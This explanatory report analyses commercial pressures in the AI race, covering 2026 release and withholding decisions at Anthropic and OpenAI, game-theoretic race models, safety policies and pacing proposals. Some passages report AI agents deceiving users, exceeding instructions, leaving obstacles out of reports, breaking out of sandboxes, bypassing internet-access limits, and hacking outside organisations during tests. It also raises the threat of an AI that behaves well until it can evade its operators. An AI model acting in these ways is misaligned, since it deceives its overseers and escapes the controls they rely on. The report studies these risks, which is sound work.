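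The appeal to responsibility is therefore a fairly weak objection to Christiano's forecast when many developers are close together, since the forecast comes true if even one of them sells. The objection is much stronger if one developer is far ahead, because then only that developer has to refrain from selling. A sensible developer that is only slightly ahead may conclude that its restraint would achieve nothing, and so be less likely to hold back.

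Holding AI back could even produce the sudden change that Christiano considers unlikely. He told Yudkowsky that he would expect a hard takeoff (a very fast one) if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Similarly, if every developer kept its best systems in-house for a year before selling them, customers would get a year's progress at once.

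### What developers did in 2026

The inequality has no term for harm to other people. A developer that cares about such harm, or expects to pay for it, should add the expected cost of misuse and accidents to the left-hand side. This is the important term for 2026, because developers' stated reasons for holding systems back are mostly about misuse and accidents.

Willison reported on 7 April that Anthropic had not released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote, after using up to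 $100 million in free credits. Giving access to Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, fits the company's stated reason much better than an attempt to keep the model from rivals.

Anthropic soon invited about 150 more organisations to join the group, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports a total of roughly 200 by June.

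On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a way to sell a model of that class to everyone. It released the same underlying model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, routes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and copying the model to a less capable model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

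Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as generally available in September and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

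A developer gives up much less with this kind of partial release than by withholding the system entirely. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% with its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so most scientists would hardly notice the difference. A security firm would notice it, but can apply for access to Mythos.

The head start also seems to have helped defenders. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each new generation of Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. He was speaking in support of Anthropic's launch, so this isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that a temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit, because an attacker with the same model can't exploit a flaw that a company has already fixed.

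OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework doesn't forbid releasing a model at that level. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying a model at the lower "High" level, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

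GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of withholding, because OpenAI cancelled its planned October release. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the limits of what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI was worried about accidents, whereas Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview was misuse.

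While it waited, OpenAI lost only the additional profit from an upgrade, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the meantime. It isn't clear how much better GPT-6.2 Astra behaves than the cancelled model, because the comparisons that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* are with GPT-6 Astra. According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

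According to the same safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" level for AI self-improvement. A developer following OpenBrain's strategy would be most reluctant to sell this kind of model, but OpenAI sold it with additional safeguards.

Jackson approved of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not make it. The inequality supports his concern. A developer loses all the sales if it withholds a system, but would usually pay for only part of the damage if it releases one. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage and cares only about its own costs, it will release some systems that do almost ten times as much damage as they earn in profit.

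By late November some employees wanted to go much further than delaying one model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, people at the two companies were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option of offering the new models' abilities only through products for business, science and mathematics.

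Neither company has adopted any of these as a general policy. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back a release even at a commercial cost, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the staff are right that the new models are hard to control, withholding them would protect the public from misuse but leave them running inside the two companies, where employees would use them to build the next ones.

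## What does the pull to go early do to safety?

Testing takes up time in which an early developer hopes to profit. Four weeks of testing uses more than half of a typical seven-week lead. A developer that expects its rivals to overtake it therefore has a reason to test less, and so do its rivals.

Going early can also make AI safer. A weaker system usually does less damage when it fails, and its failures show developers and governments what to fix before a stronger one arrives.

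### Is a gradual arrival safer?

Sam Altman has written that he and many of his colleagues think the safest path combines an early start with a slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study each system before the next one exists and use it to help make the next one safe. Governments usually respond to problems they can already see, and a slow takeoff would give them time to write rules after the first very powerful systems but before AGI. If the strongest system came in one jump, the safeguards developed for earlier systems might all fail on it.

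People who hold this view also think takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. As long as only a few companies can build the best systems, those companies can more easily agree to slow down. (In 2023 they were all Western, but Chinese developers are now only about seven months behind.) If AI development started later, there might also be a large stock of computing power not yet used for AI, which would let a developer scale up abruptly.

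Starting early leaves less time to prepare before takeoff begins. Suppose it brings AGI forward by 12 months and makes takeoff six months longer. Takeoff then starts 18 months sooner, so for safety not to suffer, each extra month of takeoff has to be at least as useful as three months of preparation beforehand. That is plausible for testing safeguards, which works best on powerful systems, but less so for negotiating treaties, which can take years whether or not powerful AI exists.

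Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give two reasons why safety research might depend on progress in frontier AI. Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the safety research themselves. If safety research can only advance as fast as AI does, slowing AI down does little to improve safety.

The main objection is that early deployment also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. Sales pay for the next training run, and a visible success attracts investors and competitors. A developer also can't simply choose a slow takeoff. If AI has a capability threshold, going early may just bring the jump in capability forward. Early systems also give no warning of failures that appear only in stronger ones, such as an AI that behaves well until it can act against its operators without getting caught.

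### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model of how racing affects safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which everyone expects to be extremely powerful. The model has four quantities:

- n, the number of teams
- c, a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ
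- s, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- e, the hostility between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is a team's skill and s is its level of precaution. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

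Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and hostility is at its maximum. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can win by choosing just under 0.2. B considers a win by A worthless, so it prefers to take this option, which gives it almost a 20% chance of success. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where B can't get ahead even with no precautions. A wins as the more capable team, but the chance of disaster is 70%.

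If hostility is only 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.6. B could still win by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, but it does equally well by letting A win, since a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much to B is also worth 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the hostility e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead of a hostile rival takes almost no precautions.

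These results are for one pair of teams. When μ is 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

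Risk rises with the number of teams, with hostility between them and, more surprisingly, with information about capabilities. Teams without this information all behave like an average competitor and choose the same safety level, μ/(en). A team will gamble on less safety if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and knows a rival is close behind.

There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information if skill matters little and hostility is low. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

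Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the conditions that are dangerous in the model resemble today's. Several developers are only weeks apart, and they publish enough test results for each to see roughly where the others stand.

### Second prizes and profits along the way

The model leaves out the incentive that the early-training argument describes. No team earns anything from a weaker system before the race ends, and each team chooses its safety level only once. A losing team also gets 1 − e however close it came to winning, and only because it may not mind a rival's success.

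Adding a second prize has the same effect as reducing hostility. If the loser earns 70% as much as the winner, e is 0.3, and team A in the example can take full precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar payoff to study two players, such as countries, that choose between racing and a moratorium. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The paper sets the safety level at 0.85 for a player that races and 1 for one that doesn't. In a simplified version with two equal countries, a country that races alone and is certain to win has an expected payoff of 0.85. If neither races and each has an even chance of winning safely, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. Racing alone is therefore worthwhile only if W exceeds 0.3.

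*To regulate or not* (2019) adds profits before the finish. Its race has many rounds, and in each one the teams share the market in proportion to their speed. Unsafe teams are faster, but they sometimes get caught and then earn nothing for that round. Suppose cutting corners makes a team 50% faster. Against one careful rival, its market share rises from 50% to 60%, so cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught in a round is below about 17%. Early profits therefore reward carelessness sooner, but they also let customers and regulators punish it by taking those profits away.

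Askell and colleagues point out that the pressure to cut corners depends on how much being first is worth. A company that can enter the market late and do just as well has little reason to give up safety. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Companies may be trying to stay ahead of each other indefinitely.

An endless race still rewards speed, particularly when the gap is small. But a company that loses one round can win the next, so it has reason to consider the long term. Damage to its reputation will reduce its sales for years, and it can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. In a race that ends with a decisive strategic advantage, the winner needn't worry about its reputation afterwards. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress could make even an endless race more like a game played only once, because regulators and courts would react too slowly.

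Commercially, AI in 2026 looks more like an endless race than one with a finish line. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it lost first place, so second place is still lucrative. But a developer that expects a decisive advantage to be close may act as if there were a finish line. The pressure to cut corners on safety could therefore rise sharply just as the systems become most dangerous.

### When would profit-seeking firms slow down?

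*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an endless race between two firms that earn profits throughout. Each firm can change its development speed at any time, from zero up to a maximum. The level of AI that people know how to handle safely rises at a constant rate. When the best AI is above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

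Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's own development at full speed adds 60 percentage points to its annual profit growth, its rival's subtracts 40, and safety advances at half the full speed of AI. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 10% a year, which is 10 percentage points less. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses 30 percentage points of growth.

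Whether the firms race depends on these two costs. If racing carries a disaster risk below about 10% a year, the firms won't keep to a safe pace. Between 10% and 30%, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Above 30%, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would slow down even if its rival didn't. The firms tolerate such high risks because they count only their own lost profits. They would slow down at lower risks if they also counted everyone else's losses.

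Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80% of AI's full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%. But if AI is already far above the safe level, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that firms prefer to race. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to sustain if it starts early.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a new system only when its developer deploys it, a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and profits discounted at 25% a year, pacing still works if rivals' response is delayed by up to about four months when the disaster risk is 11% a year, eight months when it is 12%, and three and a half years when it is 20%. When the risk is near the lower limit, an ordinary period of internal deployment could undermine the agreement.

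Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety research needs frontier systems to study, a pause slows safety research too and achieves less than their model implies. They also assume that a system causes no risk until its developer deploys it, but some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that a system could cause risk before then.

Fudenberg and Koh's model and the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues seem to lead to different conclusions about whether information helps safety. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so information also lets them detect when one of them breaks an agreement. Publishing capabilities therefore helps mainly when firms have an agreement to enforce.

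People seem to respond to competition in much the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race and their opponent's earlier choices affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general attitude to risk predicted little. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are weak evidence about companies, but they suggest that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones might not change much.

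### What developers' safety policies say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that account for what competitors do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

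The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on sale, a second may add little to the total. A developer could therefore honestly conclude that relaxing its rules does no meaningful harm. If several developers reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, apart from any extra margin of safety each still keeps.

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic gives the same reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others carried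 on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, a category intended to match AI that can compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safety measures.

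Neither promise covers a race against a close competitor with poor safety, which is the most dangerous case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The policy also doesn't say how long a significant lead is. If it means six months, then judging by the recent record, Anthropic would rarely have one, and it would struggle to prove that it had one because competitors keep their best systems internal. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Any company can do that, and the clarification gives competitors nothing to rely on.

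Tying a pause to a lead makes some sense, because a leader with months to spare can use them for testing without losing its position. But a developer that takes this approach must then want a lead for the sake of safety, and its effort to get one puts pressure on everyone else.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without waiting for their competitors. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded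 by halting external hacking tests and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later.

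These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic account of the race, since a few weeks is a large part of a typical lead. They are also evidence that weaker systems reveal problems while the damage is still limited. But the agents in these cases failed during training and testing, so developers didn't have to release a system to learn from it. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

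In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal, "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's essay called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither company made the same kind of commitment about pace.

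More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This is a more modest request than a pause, and the tools are needed because nobody can yet verify that every major developer has slowed down.

Others disagreed. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Donald Trump said reining in AI required only a smart president.

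Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and Forbes describe it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could help outsiders learn what a company is doing, but none limits how fast it trains new models. In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

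### What would change the incentive?

Mutual pacing, in which all developers slow down together, reduces the loss each one expects from being overtaken by a rival. Each gives up some months of profit but keeps its position.

Each developer would need to know that the others weren't secretly training or using stronger systems. Inspectors can see large data centres and measure how much electricity they use, but they can't tell from this whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. They would also need records from inside the companies, and they would need them within months if the risk is close to the lower limit in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

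An agreement among the leading companies would also have to account for developers outside it. The best open-weight models are about four months behind, so a four-month pause could let them catch up. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it exists to stop collusion that harms consumers. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on research, but an agreement to delay better products could look like collusion, so companies might need a government's approval.

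Outside evaluators raise the chance that a careless developer gets caught. In the example from *To regulate or not*, cutting corners stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 17%. Evaluators also help customers, who can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge flight software. Evaluators need access to both internal and released models, and the freedom to publish bad news. Anthropic says it will ask its external reviewers for a public report and restrict only what they say about confidential matters. The company still selects its reviewers, but since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to approve its choices.

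Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, which it might otherwise leave out of its calculations. Askell and colleagues think this helps explain why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market first, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. For liability to work, a court must establish which system caused the harm and whether its developer was careless, so developers would have to keep detailed logs. Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion, caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay at most 15% of the cost, and probably much less, since its shares would collapse.

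A windfall clause is a promise to share extraordinarily large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies the idea using the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Sharing profits narrows the gap between winning and losing, as lower hostility does. In the earlier example with maximum hostility, suppose the winner gives a fifth of its prize to the loser. Team B then has less reason to undercut team A, and A can raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.4. If the money goes to the public instead, A's safety level stays at 0.3 unless the teams care about the public's share.

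Auditors could verify profits more easily than a slowdown, but the clause would have to define profit carefully. A clause based on Anthropic's operating profit would have collected almost nothing from April to September 2026, because nearly all the gain was in the value of the company's shares. A clause that gave shares in the company to rivals or the public would have collected a great deal, and would have reduced the reward that is currently developers' strongest incentive to go early. No clause would bind a developer that had already gained a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could force it to pay.
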